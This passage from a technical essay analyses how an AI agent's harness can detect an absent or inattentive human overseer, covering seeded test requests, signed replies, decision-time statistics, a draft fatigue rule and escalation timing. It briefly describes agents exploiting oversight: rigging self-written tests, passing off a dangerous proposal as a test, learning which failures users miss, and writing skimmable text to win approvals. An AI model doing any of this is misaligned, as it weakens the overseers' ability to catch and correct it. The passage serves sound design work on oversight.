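Here r is the original reliability. With ten items, k is 0.1 and the reliability falls to 0.19. Ten seeded requests would therefore be a poor basis for ranking engineers who are all fairly careful. They may be enough to detect an engineer who has stopped reading, because the difference between that engineer and a careful one is much larger.

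It is less clear whether TIP keeps screeners vigilant. People tend to miss things that seldom appear, so adding fictional threats should help. In a simulation of video surveillance reported in FMLink's *Carnegie Mellon* (2013), participants missed about 45% of threats when only two appeared in two hours. But the four years of airport data have no comparison group without TIP, so the hit rate may have risen because screening improved or because screeners had seen the same images before. TIP may even cause some mistakes, since a screener who learns that a bag contains no fictional item may wrongly assume it is safe.

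The hit rate also leaves out screeners' false alarms. A screener who rejects everything would get a perfect score on seeded bad requests, so a test needs seeded good requests too.

### What one wrong approval shows

Suppose that an attentive engineer rejects 90% of seeded bad requests and an inattentive one rejects 20%. Before the test, the probability that she is inattentive is 10%. These numbers are made up. If she approves a seeded bad request, Bayes' rule gives

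P(inattentive | approved) = 0.1 × 0.8 ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 47%

One wrong approval is therefore slightly more likely to come from an attentive engineer than from an inattentive one, because attentive engineers are nine times as common, even though they make far fewer mistakes. After a second wrong approval, the probability that the engineer is inattentive rises to 88%. If she correctly rejects the first request instead, the probability falls from 10% to 2%. After one wrong approval and one correct rejection, it is 16%.

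The designer can trade false alarms against missed detections by changing the number of seeded items and the rule. For 1,000 tests, with an attentive engineer in 900 and an inattentive one in 100, the expected results are:

| Alarm rule | False alarms, out of 900 | Missed detections, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| One item, approved | 90 | 20 |
| Two items, both approved | 9 | 36 |
| Two items, at least one approved | 171 | 4 |
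| Three items, at least two approved | 25 | 10 |

The third item improves on the single-item rule in both columns, but it takes more of the engineer's time and lengthens the detection delay.

These figures assume that the results are independent. If two seeded requests contain the same obscure fault, an attentive engineer who doesn't know about it will approve both. The second approval then adds almost no evidence, so the probability stays near 47% instead of rising to 88%. The faults should therefore differ, and a careful engineer should be able to find each one from the material in the request.

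The difficulty of the items also matters. Suppose they are so easy that an attentive engineer rejects 99% of them and an inattentive one rejects 80%. A wrong approval is then stronger evidence of inattention, raising its probability to 69%, but the test misses 80 of the 100 inattentive engineers. The designer can estimate the attentive rate by asking colleagues to review the items carefully. The inattentive rate is harder to estimate because colleagues can't realistically be inattentive on request.

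### Checking who answered

A seeded item tests whether someone judged a request correctly, but that person may not be the engineer. An authenticated reply addresses this. The harness sends a random number with each request. After the engineer enters a PIN or uses her fingerprint, her phone signs the number and the text of the request with a secret key. The harness can check that the signature came from her key, and the random number stops anyone from reusing an old approval.

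Signing in once in the morning is weaker evidence, because a colleague or an assistant program could use the open session later. The harness should require a new signature for each irreversible action. Even a new signature doesn't show that the overseer is paying attention, because she may press her thumb to the sensor by reflex, as the Italian drivers pressed their button.

Combining a signature with a content question makes it harder for software to answer alone. However, an assistant program could write the correct answer, so that the engineer only has to supply her fingerprint. The agent would then receive a correct, authenticated reply even if she had read neither the question nor the answer.

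### How often to ask

Every challenge uses some of the attention it is meant to test. At 60 mph, a driver who did nothing but answer the alerter could face 720 cycles in an eight-hour shift, and a response repeated that often is likely to become a reflex. As with the command-loss timer, the engineer's ordinary replies can postpone the next presence check. This applies especially to a correction or a reasoned rejection, which is much better evidence than a tap that the engineer is present.

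Seeded items should be less frequent, because each one takes as long as a real review. Suppose the engineer handles 20 requests a day, and the harness adds two seeded items that take her five minutes each, or 10 minutes a day in total. If a single wrong approval raises the alarm, she will cause about one false alarm every five working days even if she stays attentive. If it takes two wrong approvals to raise the alarm, an inattentive engineer will make them after two and a half seeded items on average, which takes a little over a day. If only 2.9% of requests were seeded, as at the airport, it would take more than four days.

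Seeded items are better at detecting that an overseer has gradually started approving requests automatically than at detecting that she is drowsy on a given night. If the agent wants to delete backups at 02:00, asking her a question about the content of that request is more useful than checking how she handled a seeded item last Thursday. Waking her for a seeded item would be worse still, because it would make her more tired for the real request.

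The tests should come at irregular times, because an engineer who expects one at ten every morning can pay attention only then. Instead of adding more tests, a designer can reduce the workload. The European Union limits X-ray screeners to 20 minutes at a time to keep their performance from declining, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how it changes over time.

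### Whether the agent may send a fictitious request

A seeded item leads the engineer to believe, for a while, that the agent intends to do something it doesn't. The case for allowing this is that other challenges don't test her judgement. She can tap a button, copy a number and supply a fingerprint while approving every dangerous request. If she has agreed to the tests in advance, they resemble an unannounced fire drill. The airport screeners also knew that the software was monitoring them in this way.

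The case against fictitious requests is that oversight depends on the engineer being able to believe what the agent tells her. Once some requests are fictitious, she may dismiss a real emergency as a test. If she catches the agent proposing something dangerous, it can claim that it was testing her. An agent that writes its own tests could also make them easy in order to keep a careless overseer, or unfair in order to discredit a strict one. Even if she has been told about the testing programme in general, each fictitious request is still false.

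These objections are strongest when the agent itself writes and sends the items. A separate program can insert them instead, as TIP does, so that the agent never has to deceive its overseer. If a separate program does this and the engineer has given informed consent, seeded items seem justifiable where a wrong approval could do serious harm, but hard to justify for an agent that only restarts web servers. Anyone who thinks an overseer should never receive a false request could use old requests openly labelled as exercises, but these measure how well she performs when she knows she is being tested.

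An approved seeded item must also have no effect. Several safeguards can work together:

- The separate program records the item's identifier in a sealed list before sending it, so nobody can relabel a real request as a test afterwards.
- The program that carries out actions checks this list and refuses any seeded item. If it can't read the list, it refuses every risky action.
- The request names a dummy target, so that nothing of value is lost if the list fails.
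- An approval can't authorise a real request or create a standing permission for similar ones.
- The engineer learns that the item was fictitious as soon as she answers, or when the harness withdraws it unanswered. Otherwise she might start deleting files by hand, or spend the night investigating a fault that doesn't exist.
- The log marks the item as seeded and keeps it out of any data used to train the agent. A mistaken approval could otherwise teach the agent that the dangerous action was acceptable.

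If the test adds a bad step to a real request, the overseer's answer can't count as approval of the original request. The harness should then show her the request without that step and ask for a new decision, just as the airport screener has to examine the bag again.

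## Signs of inattention in the replies that do arrive

Seeded items test an overseer's judgement directly, but each one takes up her time. Checking her ordinary replies takes none, and the harness already logs when she opened each request, when she answered and what she answered. A detector needs that record because an inattentive overseer's replies still stop every timer described so far. If the engineer opens the request to delete the backups at 02:11:20 and taps "approve" at 02:11:22, her response latency is normal and her phone sends a read receipt, even though she approved the request two seconds after opening it.

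### Why attention fades

The experimental study of this problem began in the 1940s, when the Royal Air Force worried that radar operators hunting submarines were missing faint signals late in a watch. The psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a blank dial whose pointer moved one step every second. They had to press a key whenever the pointer jumped two steps, which happened rarely and at irregular intervals. Their accuracy dropped by about 10 to 15% after the first half hour of a two-hour session, then declined more slowly. Psychologists call this decline the *vigilance decrement*.

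An approval queue resembles Mackworth's dial in that nearly everything on it is harmless and the overseer has to notice the rare exception. But she doesn't have to stare at it for two hours, as his subjects did, and recognising a dangerous request takes reasoning as well as eyesight. His results are a reason to expect some decline in overseers' attention, but they can't be used to estimate its size.

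Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the source of the 13.6% catch rate mentioned earlier, gives a closer measurement. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do coding work in a test environment. Once per session, the software replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, effectively a seeded item. Only 143 testers rejected it. The catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

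This looks like a vigilance decrement, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Testers who click quickly may get through more prompts, so the group that saw the command late may have included more careless people from the start. The testers also had no code of their own to lose, and Anthropic published the result to justify replacing most prompts with an automatic check. Even if the figures are taken at face value, fatigue plays a fairly small role, because five in six testers missed the command when they had hardly begun.

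### How often people approve

The 97% approval rate mentioned earlier also comes from Anthropic. Resilient Cyber's newsletter *the human in the loop illusion* cites an older figure of 93%. The users, the commands and the rules for when a prompt appears may all have changed between the two figures, so the rise doesn't show that people became more careless.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. A plan describes what the agent intends to do, so it gives people more to disagree with than a single command does. Because the approval rate depends heavily on what the agent asks, a detector should compare an overseer's approvals only with approvals of the same kind of request.

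Approvals are harder to interpret when the user is experienced. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites records from millions of Claude Code sessions in which experienced users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. These users seem to have stopped checking every step and started watching the work as a whole. A detector based only on approvals would rate them as less attentive than beginners. Unprompted interruptions are good evidence of attention, so the harness should log them too.

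In a survey of 203 developers by Wu and colleagues, 61% of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code also often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than other developers. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, and the survey can't show why the two go together. Still, the results are a reason not to treat the engineer's thoughtful edits to a configuration file as proof that she also examines the agent's commands.

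Some overseers stop answering prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) traces 105 of 290 reports partly to user review. In 80 of those, the user had switched on a mode that allows every action without asking, because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of prompts per session. The log should keep actions allowed this way separate from the overseer's own replies, as with automatic denials.

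### Four signs and their innocent explanations

**Decision time shorter than reading time.** Adults read English silently at about 240 words a minute, so the engineer needs about 30 seconds to read a 120-word proposal. If she approves it two seconds after opening it, she probably hasn't read it. But she may already have read the preview on her lock screen, discussed the deletion with a colleague, or approved the same routine request fifty times.

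A fast approval is a sign of inattention only if there is enough text to read. Most approval prompts in working products show only a raw command on one line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). An overseer can read that in two seconds, so a careless approval may be no faster than a careful one. Reading the line may also not be enough to judge the request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of a prompt to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. The harness should therefore base the minimum reply time on the material the overseer needs to judge the request, and log whether the overseer opened it.

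Wu and colleagues had a similar problem with their own questionnaire, which some people had rushed through. The completion times of 379 respondents seemed to form two groups, so they fitted two lognormal curves, one for rapid answers and one for careful ones. A time of 13.2 minutes was equally likely under either curve, and they excluded everyone who had taken less than 13 minutes. A designer could fit two curves to an overseer's decision times. The method finds two groups if they exist, but it can't show that the fast group was careless, because an expert overseer's fast decisions might be the ones about the web-server restarts.

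**An unbroken run of approvals.** Suppose an attentive engineer approves 97% of routine commands because 97% deserve it, an inattentive one approves everything, and the probability that she is inattentive starts at 10%. An attentive engineer would approve 20 commands in a row 54% of the time (0.97²⁰), so after such a run

P(inattentive) = 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.54) = 17%

Twenty approvals have barely moved the estimate. But if an attentive person would approve only 61% of plans and she approves ten in a row, the probability that she is inattentive rises to 94%. A run of approvals is therefore strong evidence of inattention only where an attentive overseer would often have objected. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, cautions against reading such a run as growing trust, because repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure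 to keep the work moving.

**No edits or questions.** A reviewer who never changes a proposal or asks for more information may not be thinking about the proposals. But they may also be clear and correct, or the phone application may offer only two buttons. The harness can rule out a lack of buttons by recording which actions her screen offered.

**Identical wording.** If the engineer answers "looks good, go ahead" to everything, her replies contain nothing specific to the requests. That is a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't show that she has stopped paying attention, because her company may require that wording or her phone may suggest it. In Wu's survey, two passes by a language model and automatic tests for signs such as repeated ratings and near-identical text picked out 38 responses as suspicious. After reading them, the researchers excluded only seven. Unusual wording can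 occasionally settle the matter, as when one written answer in the survey began "A strong survey response would be:", which suggests that a language model produced it.

To address many of these innocent explanations, Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether review time grows with the complexity of the request and whether the overseer asks for more information when the stakes rise. An expert may approve a restart in three seconds because she knows what it does, but she should take longer over a request that affects three weeks of backups. If she takes three seconds over both, expertise is a much less convincing explanation.

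### Busy participants who missed the defect

All four signs depend on an attentive overseer behaving differently from an inattentive one. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well behaviour reveals the quality of oversight in *Looks Fine to Me*. They asked 36 people to complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. Participants' code had to pass automatic checks before they could hand in each task, and the instructions warned them that these checks covered only basic functions.

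The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the checks in two, and contained a *silent defect*, an error that the checks missed, in the other two. For example, one function had to total a member's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's version ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't expose this, but a test with one charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

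The study yielded 71 usable attempts at tasks with a silent defect:

| Stage the participant reached | Attempts, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the required one | 65 |
| Made a check aimed at a risk in this particular task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could expose the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes, making 28 in all. In five attempts, the participant misread evidence that was on the screen.

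All 28 people who fixed the defect made an extra check, but so did 37 of the 43 who didn't fix it. Knowing that someone made an extra check therefore raises the chance that they fixed the defect only from 39% to 43%. A detector that raised an alarm when it saw no extra check would have caught six of the 43 failures.

Halfway through the session, after three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done. In the second half they fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28% in the first, although the share of attempts with an extra check stayed at about 91%. Participants were aiming their checks better and interpreting the results better, but a detector that counted checks would have registered no change.

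This limits every sign based on activity. The log can show that the engineer opened the file list, scrolled through it and asked a question. Whether those actions could have revealed the fault depends on what the fault is, and the harness hasn't identified it. If it had, it could block the request without her. Seeded items avoid this problem because the tester chose the fault.

The time participants spent was a better guide than their activity to whether they resolved the defect. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on successful attempts and 5.8 minutes on the others, though the longer time must include some of the work of correcting the code. They also spent more of that time without typing when they succeeded, 62% against 43%. Typing speed and cursor movement did not distinguish successful attempts from the others, and neither eye movements nor heart rate was reliable. These results support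 the earlier objection to treating key presses as a sign of engagement.

Asking overseers whether they are sure would add little. In 34 of the 43 failures, participants rated their confidence at four or five out of five. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, but only when compared with their own ratings on other tasks. The sixteen people who resolved one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough, on average, on the task where they succeeded. This suggests that a detector should compare an overseer with her own past behaviour rather than with a standard for everyone.

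The study measured whether people resolved defects, which depends on skill as well as attention. Beginners resolved 17% of silent defects and advanced programmers 57%, so some of the failures were probably due to a lack of skill. The tasks were also short, and some participants said they put in less effort because little was at stake. But these weaknesses affect the size of the numbers more than the main result, which is that people who were plainly active often did nothing that could have exposed the mistake.

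An overseer who has just caught an error may not stay alert for long. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people had tasks in that second order, so Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. If it holds up, a detector should give little weight to an error the overseer caught an hour earlier.

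### How oversight wears down the overseer

Overseers can become inattentive because they are tired or busy, but Mitchell and colleagues argue that the job itself also causes inattention, and that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on what Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation: the more work a machine does, the less its operator practises the skills needed to take over, and the less she knows about the current situation when something goes wrong. An engineer who manages backups herself knows which ones are the only copies. After a year of approving the agent's proposals instead, she may no longer remember, and may not realise that she needs to check.

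Training can reinforce the problem if the system counts a tired overseer's approvals as successes. This rewards confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which make scrutiny harder and lead to more inattentive approvals. It can happen without anyone intending it, whenever training measures approval but the real goal is correct action that has been carefully examined. The paper also raises the possibility that a model could learn which failures its users tend to miss.

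This loop would make inattention harder to detect, because it would change the signs along with the behaviour. Decision times would fall and approvals would rise, but the same would happen if the agent had simply become clearer and more reliable. The paper suggests tracking whether the agent's style changes, for instance towards more confident or more skimmable text, as signs of fatigue increase. It also argues that developers should train on approvals only if they audit them against an independent measure of oversight. For the maintenance agent, that could mean comparing approvals with the results of seeded items before training on any of them.

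In their position paper, Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence for the individual steps of the loop, including studies of lost skills and of people's preference for agreeable systems, but they describe the loop as a potential one and don't demonstrate it in a deployed agent. They also consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorise actions, often in the middle of a long plan. The participants in *Looks Fine to Me* improved once they saw their mistakes, which gives the objection some support, though engineers don't normally get a list of the bad requests they have approved.

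### Detecting a change in decision times

If an overseer's own past is the right comparison, the detector must be able to identify a change in her decision times. A single fast approval isn't enough evidence of a change. Suppose that when the engineer is paying full attention, her decision times are lognormal, with a median of 45 seconds and a log standard deviation of 1. About one in seven of her approvals would still take less than 15 seconds.

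The *cumulative-sum test*, or CUSUM, adds up weak evidence from successive observations. The statistician E. S. Page published it in 1954 for factory inspection, where a machine can drift out of adjustment without producing any single item that is obviously wrong.

The designer first chooses the change to look for, here a drop in the median from 45 seconds to 15. Each approval then gets a score, the logarithm of how much more probable its decision time d is under the 15-second curve than under the 45-second one. With a standard deviation of 1, this works out to

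score = ln(45 ÷ 15) × ln(26 ÷ d) = 1.10 × ln(26 ÷ d)

where 26 seconds is the point halfway between 15 and 45 on a logarithmic scale. A faster approval scores above zero and a slower one below. The detector keeps a running total S and never lets it fall below zero:

new S = the larger of 0 and (old S + score)

It raises the alarm when S reaches a chosen level, here 5.

| Decision time | Score | Approvals in a row that raise the alarm |
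|---|---|---|
| 3 s | +2.37 | 3 |
| 15 s | +0.60 | 9 |
| 26 s | 0 | Never |
| 45 s | −0.60 | Never |

Eight approvals at 15 seconds each bring S to 4.83, and a ninth raises it to 5.43. At 3 seconds each, two approvals bring S to 4.74, and a third raises it above 7.

The floor at zero stops a good record from hiding a later change. Without it, 100 careful approvals at 45 seconds would take S down to about −60, and the alarm would then not sound until the engineer's 109th approval at 15 seconds.

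A standard approximation gives these averages for three alarm levels:

| Alarm level | Approvals between false alarms | Approvals until the alarm after a drop to 15 s |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | About 110 | 5 or 6 |
| 5 | About 870 | 9 |
| 8 | About 18,000 | 14 |

At 20 requests a day, a level of 5 gives a false alarm about every 44 working days and detects a real change within half a day. A simpler rule, such as raising an alarm for any approval under 3 seconds, does worse on both counts. It would raise a false alarm about once in 300 approvals and take an average of 19 approvals to detect the drop to 15 seconds.

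These figures assume that all requests are alike. If the engineer normally takes 15 seconds over a web-server restart, nine restarts in a row will raise the alarm even though her behavior hasn't changed. The harness should therefore divide each decision time by her usual time for that kind of request before scoring it. It should also keep the baseline fixed. If it recalculates her median from the last 50 approvals, a gradual decline in her attention will shift the baseline too.

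However well the designer sets it up, the test will make two kinds of error. It will miss an engineer who was inattentive from her first day, because there is no change to detect. It will also eventually flag an engineer who has become faster because she has learned the system. After such an alarm, the designer can use a few seeded items to check whether her judgement is still sound and, if it is, set a new baseline.

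CUSUM also detects only changes in speed. If an engineer opens a request, leaves to make coffee and approves the request when she returns four minutes later, the long decision time pushes S towards zero.

### A fatigue rule in an Internet-Draft

*The Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) combines several of these signs in a written rule. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. The draft has one author, and the IETF hasn't endorsed it. The thresholds below come from version 07, dated 5 September 2026.

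In the proposal, a program outside the agent computes a *Human Readiness Score* from 0 to 1 before it accepts each approval. The score is a weighted average of five parts:

- Response time (weight 0.25) scores 1 at the overseer's usual speed for the session and falls to 0 at three seconds per decision.
- Variety of decisions (0.20) falls to 0 after ten identical decisions in a row.
- Written reasons (0.20) is the share of recommended explanations that the overseer supplied.
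- Session length (0.20) scores 1 during the first quarter of the permitted session and falls to 0 at the limit.
- Emotional state (0.15) falls with signs such as erratic response times or negative language in the written reasons.

The fatigue rule applies when the score is below 0.40 and at least one of these signs is present: a fall of more than 60% in response time over the last five approvals, three consecutive approvals in under ten seconds each, or written reasons for fewer than 10% of the approvals that should have them. The program then shows the overseer the reason for the interruption and stops accepting her approvals for a rest period, by default 30 minutes. A score between 0.40 and 0.55 only adds a warning to the log.

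Requiring two conditions should prevent some false alarms, but the weights leave gaps, as in these two invented cases. The first engineer is early in her shift and approves everything in two seconds, pasting the same stock reason each time. The second is an expert at the end of a long shift. She approves ten restarts at eight seconds each, close to her usual nine, and leaves out the recommended reasons.

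| Part of the score | Stock reasons, two seconds | Expert, eight seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Response time | 0 | 0.83 |
| Variety of decisions | 0 | 0 |
| Written reasons | 1 | 0 |
| Session length | 1 | 0 |
| Emotional state | 1 | 1 |
| **Weighted score** | **0.55** | **0.36** |

The rule misses the first engineer, whose score isn't even low enough for a warning, and blocks the second. This is partly because the program checks whether a reason is present but, under the draft's terms, must not judge its quality. The variety score is also a problem. If 97% of requests deserve approval, an attentive overseer will approve any given ten in a row 74% of the time, and each such run scores zero.

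Sato's draft lets operators adjust the weights and thresholds within limits, so a careful operator could reduce these errors. Earlier wording would have let an overseer clear a bad score by starting a new session. Version 06 corrected this by counting earlier sessions from the same day, but the record still resets at midnight, which is a weakness for on-call engineers who work overnight. If an engineer has been approving requests since 18:00 and starts a new session at 00:05, the program treats her as if she had just started work.

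Any such rule also monitors people at work, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could reuse the data to judge performance. They add that such measures are subject to Goodhart's law, which says that measures tend to stop working once people aim at them. The draft forbids showing the score to the overseer, but its default thresholds are public, so an overseer who knows about the ten-second limit can open a request, wait eleven seconds and tap.

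In the draft's example, a purchasing agent sends 47 requests in 90 minutes. The approver's time per decision falls from 45 seconds to under three, and after the 40th approval the rule stops the queue for half an hour. Sato made up this example, so it can't show how many tired approvers the rule would catch or how many alert ones it would block.

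## Combining the signals and choosing when to raise the alarm

At 02:25 the maintenance agent may have a normal heartbeat from the engineer's laptop, a delivery receipt from her phone and no reply. These signals fit both an engineer who is about to answer and one who is asleep. To distinguish the two, the detector has to interpret its signals together.

### Which pattern points to which condition

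The first four rows below are patterns that point fairly clearly to one condition. The last four stay ambiguous.

| Heartbeat | Receipts | Latency | Challenge | Replies | Points to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop in use minutes ago | Delivered, opened | Silent, within her usual range | She taps "I'm looking at it" | None yet | Slow |
| No key press since 23:00 | Delivered, not opened | Silent, far beyond her usual range | Unanswered by two routes | None | Absent |
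| All devices stop at once | Not delivered | Silent | Test message to a dummy account fails | None | Link fault |
| Normal | Delivered, opened | Very fast | Taps promptly, but approves seeded bad requests | Approves even plans she would once have changed | Inattentive |
| Laptop running, no key press | Delivered, not opened | Silent for 25 minutes | Not sent | None | Slow or absent |
| Stopped | Not delivered | Silent | Unanswered | None | Absent or link fault |
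| Normal | Delivered, opened | Silent since | Not sent | None | Slow, absent, or a link fault on the way back |
| Normal | Delivered, opened | Fast | Not sent | Approves routine requests without comment | Practised or inattentive |

One more observation often settles an ambiguous row. If the heartbeat has stopped and the request never reached the phone, a test message to a dummy account shows whether the messaging service works, but not whether her phone is connected. If she opened the request and then went silent, a challenge query tests both whether she is there and whether her replies can reach the agent. Only seeded items or a check of her past decision times will help with the fast approvals in the last row.

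Two conditions can also hold at once. If the engineer has been asleep since 23:00 and the network fails at 01:00, she will still be unavailable after the network is repaired.

### Adding up the evidence

To combine signals, the detector can express the probability of absence as *log-odds*, the logarithm of the probability that she is absent divided by the probability that she is available. Multiplying odds then becomes addition. Each signal adds its *log-likelihood ratio*:

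ln(P(signal | absent) ÷ P(signal | available))

Each signal adds a positive number if it is more common when the overseer is absent, a negative number if it is more common when she is available, and zero if it is equally common in both cases.

The engineer's prior probability of absence is 5%, so the total starts at ln(0.05 ÷ 0.95) = −2.94. An absent engineer is always silent, and under the lognormal curve 22% of available ones are still silent after 25 minutes. The silence therefore adds ln(1 ÷ 0.22) = 1.50, which brings the total to −1.44. To turn a total L back into a probability, the detector computes

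P(absent) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−L))

which gives 19%, the same answer as the silence formula. Now suppose the laptop reports a key press at 02:20. If that happens in 2% of absences (perhaps someone else in the house is using the laptop) and 40% of the time when she is available, it adds ln(0.02 ÷ 0.40) = −3.00. The total falls to −4.44 and the probability of absence to about 1%.

### Three signals from one phone

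Adding the ratios is correct only if each one allows for the signals already counted. It is easy to count the same evidence twice because so many signals pass through the same device.

Suppose that by 02:25 the engineer hasn't opened the request, answered a phone call or tapped a challenge button. If she is absent, all three responses will be missing. If she is available but has been silent for 25 minutes, each is missing 20% of the time. (These numbers are made up.) Each missing response therefore adds ln(1 ÷ 0.20) = 1.61. Together, the three raise the total from −1.44 to 3.39, which corresponds to a 97% probability that she is absent.

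But there may be one reason for all three. Say that 15% of these silent but available engineers have left the phone in another room, where none of the three can reach them. The other 85% miss each one separately, with a probability of about 6%. All three are then missing

0.15 + 0.85 × 0.06³ = 15%

of the time, when independent signals would all be missing only 0.8% of the time. Together they add ln(1 ÷ 0.15) = 1.90, and the correct probability of absence is 61%.

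| Evidence counted at 02:25 | P(absent) |
|---|---|
| Silence only | 19% |
| Silence and one missing response | 54% |
| Silence and three missing responses, with the shared phone allowed for | 61% |
| Silence and three missing responses, treated as independent | 97% |

After the first missing response, the other two together raise the probability that the engineer is absent by seven percentage points. In 1,000 requests, all three responses will be missing for the 50 absences and for about 32 requests where the engineer is available. A designer who assumed that the three signals were independent would have expected fewer than two such false alarms.

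A designer with a long log can avoid the problem by counting how often the whole pattern occurred when the engineer later turned out to be available. With a short log, a cautious designer can group signals by whatever could stop them all, such as one phone, one network or one messaging service, and count only the strongest signal from each group. In this example the rule gives 54%, much closer to the truth than 97%. A call to a landline belongs to a different group from the phone, so it gets its own ratio.

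The silence also belongs to a group with the missed call, because an engineer who has left her phone in another room will both reply slowly and miss the call. The 20% must therefore come from past requests that had already gone 25 minutes without an answer. The figure for all requests would probably be lower, and using that lower figure would again overstate the evidence.

A detector can also go wrong by leaving out a possible cause of the silence. Suppose no delivery receipt arrives. This happens in 10% of absences, because the phone is off, in 2% of cases of slowness, where the engineer is available but silent, and in 95% of link faults. A detector that considers only absence and slowness reports a 54% probability of absence. If 1% of requests meet a link fault and the detector includes that cause, the probabilities are 51% for a link fault, 27% for absence and 22% for slowness. The first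 detector would have sent someone to find the engineer when the most likely problem was the network.

### When the alarm is worth its cost

A probability doesn't settle whether to raise the alarm, because that also depends on what the two errors cost. Let C_false be the cost of a false alarm and C_missed the cost of a missed detection. If P is the probability of absence, an alarm has an expected cost of (1 − P) × C_false, and staying silent has an expected cost of P × C_missed. The alarm is cheaper when

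P(absent) > C_false ÷ (C_false + C_missed)

If a missed detection is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 9) = 10%. This might suit a fault that is corrupting customer records, where a false alarm only wakes a colleague. If a report that somebody wants by morning has failed, the two errors might be equally bad, which puts the threshold at 50%. For a routine clean-up of old logs, waking the colleague could easily be nine times as bad as leaving the work undone, and the threshold would then be 90%.

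With the lognormal curve, each threshold corresponds to a length of silence:

| Alarm threshold | Wait if the deadline is days away | Wait if the decision is due in two hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 50% | 70 minutes | 50 minutes |
| 90% | 206 minutes | 101 minutes |

The waits in the last column are shorter because the probability also includes replies that would come after the deadline. The same agent with the same overseer needs to wait anywhere from a few minutes to over three hours, depending on the action it is considering.

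The waits also depend on the time of day. During the day, the engineer is absent for 1% of requests, and it takes about 50 minutes of silence to reach the 10% threshold when the deadline is distant. At night she is absent for 21% of requests, which is above the threshold before any silence, so an urgent night-time request should go to two people from the start.

If the agent carries on alone after an alarm, and unsupervised action would be 99 times as harmful as a delay, the agent should raise the alarm only when the probability that the overseer can't respond reaches 99%. That takes about eight and a half hours of silence.

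### The rule assumes that the agent must decide now

The threshold comes from comparing raising the alarm now with never raising it. But the agent can usually wait a few minutes and learn more, and early in the silence waiting does almost no harm.

On the night of the full disk, the alarm calls a colleague who replies as quickly as the engineer and is absent just as often. Assume his absences are independent of hers and a full disk is nine times as bad as waking him needlessly. In 1,000 such nights, the engineer would answer by 04:00 on 932 and fail to answer on 68.

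| Colleague called at | Needless calls, out of 932 | Nobody answers by 04:00, out of 68 | Total cost, in needless calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 02:06 | 613 | 5 | 658 |
| 03:00 | 46 | 8 | 118 |
| 03:30 | 14 | 15 | 149 |

With the 10% threshold, the agent calls at 02:06, and the loss is more than five times as large as if it called at 03:00. Waiting the extra 54 minutes lets most of the slow replies arrive and still leaves the colleague an hour, but waiting until 03:30 leaves him too little time.

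The simple rule works if C_missed stands for the harm of waiting a little longer, rather than the whole harm of a full disk. When records are being corrupted, every minute does damage, so the threshold is low from the start. For the disk, the harm of waiting is small at 02:06 and grows as the colleague runs out of time. The designer can use the log to build a table like this one for each kind of request and pick the row with the least total harm.

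### Escalating in stages

A detector with several thresholds can use the hour before it wakes somebody to take less disruptive steps, whereas one with a single threshold would do nothing until then. A test message disturbs nobody, and a second notification takes a few seconds of the engineer's time.

| Time | Step | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| 02:01 | Check the link | Whether the fault is in the agent's own connection or the messaging service |
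| 02:15 | Repeat the request by another route, such as a phone call in place of an app notification | Whether she missed the first one |
| 02:25 | Send a challenge query with an "I'm looking at it" button | Whether she is present but needs more time |
| 03:00 | Try a second person | Whether anyone else can decide |
| 03:30 | Declare the channel degraded | |

The link check comes first because it takes almost no effort and because the later steps mean little without it. If the connection is dead, ten unanswered messages are no evidence about the engineer.

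Each later step should avoid whatever might have blocked the one before. A phone call over the mobile network still works when the office internet is down, but a second notification from the same app may not. The second person contacted should also be someone the same problem is unlikely to affect. If both engineers are at the same leaving party, or depend on the same failed network, the first engineer's silence already makes her colleague's silence likely. Sato's Human Escalation Mechanism draft provides for an ordered list of contacts, and the designer should order it so that consecutive contacts are unlikely to be unreachable for the same reason.

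If the second and third steps bring a response from half of the available engineers who are still silent, the needless calls at 03:00 fall from 46 to 23. The steps can also end an absence, since a ringing phone may wake the engineer. The harness should log such a reply separately. Otherwise, it will look like a slow reply from an available engineer, and the detector will wait longer the next time an engineer is asleep.

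The declaration at 03:30 depends on the time left as well as on probability. The agent needs the last half hour for whatever it may safely do without approval, such as compressing some logs, so it must make the declaration even if the colleague is probably just slow.

### A car whose driver does not take over

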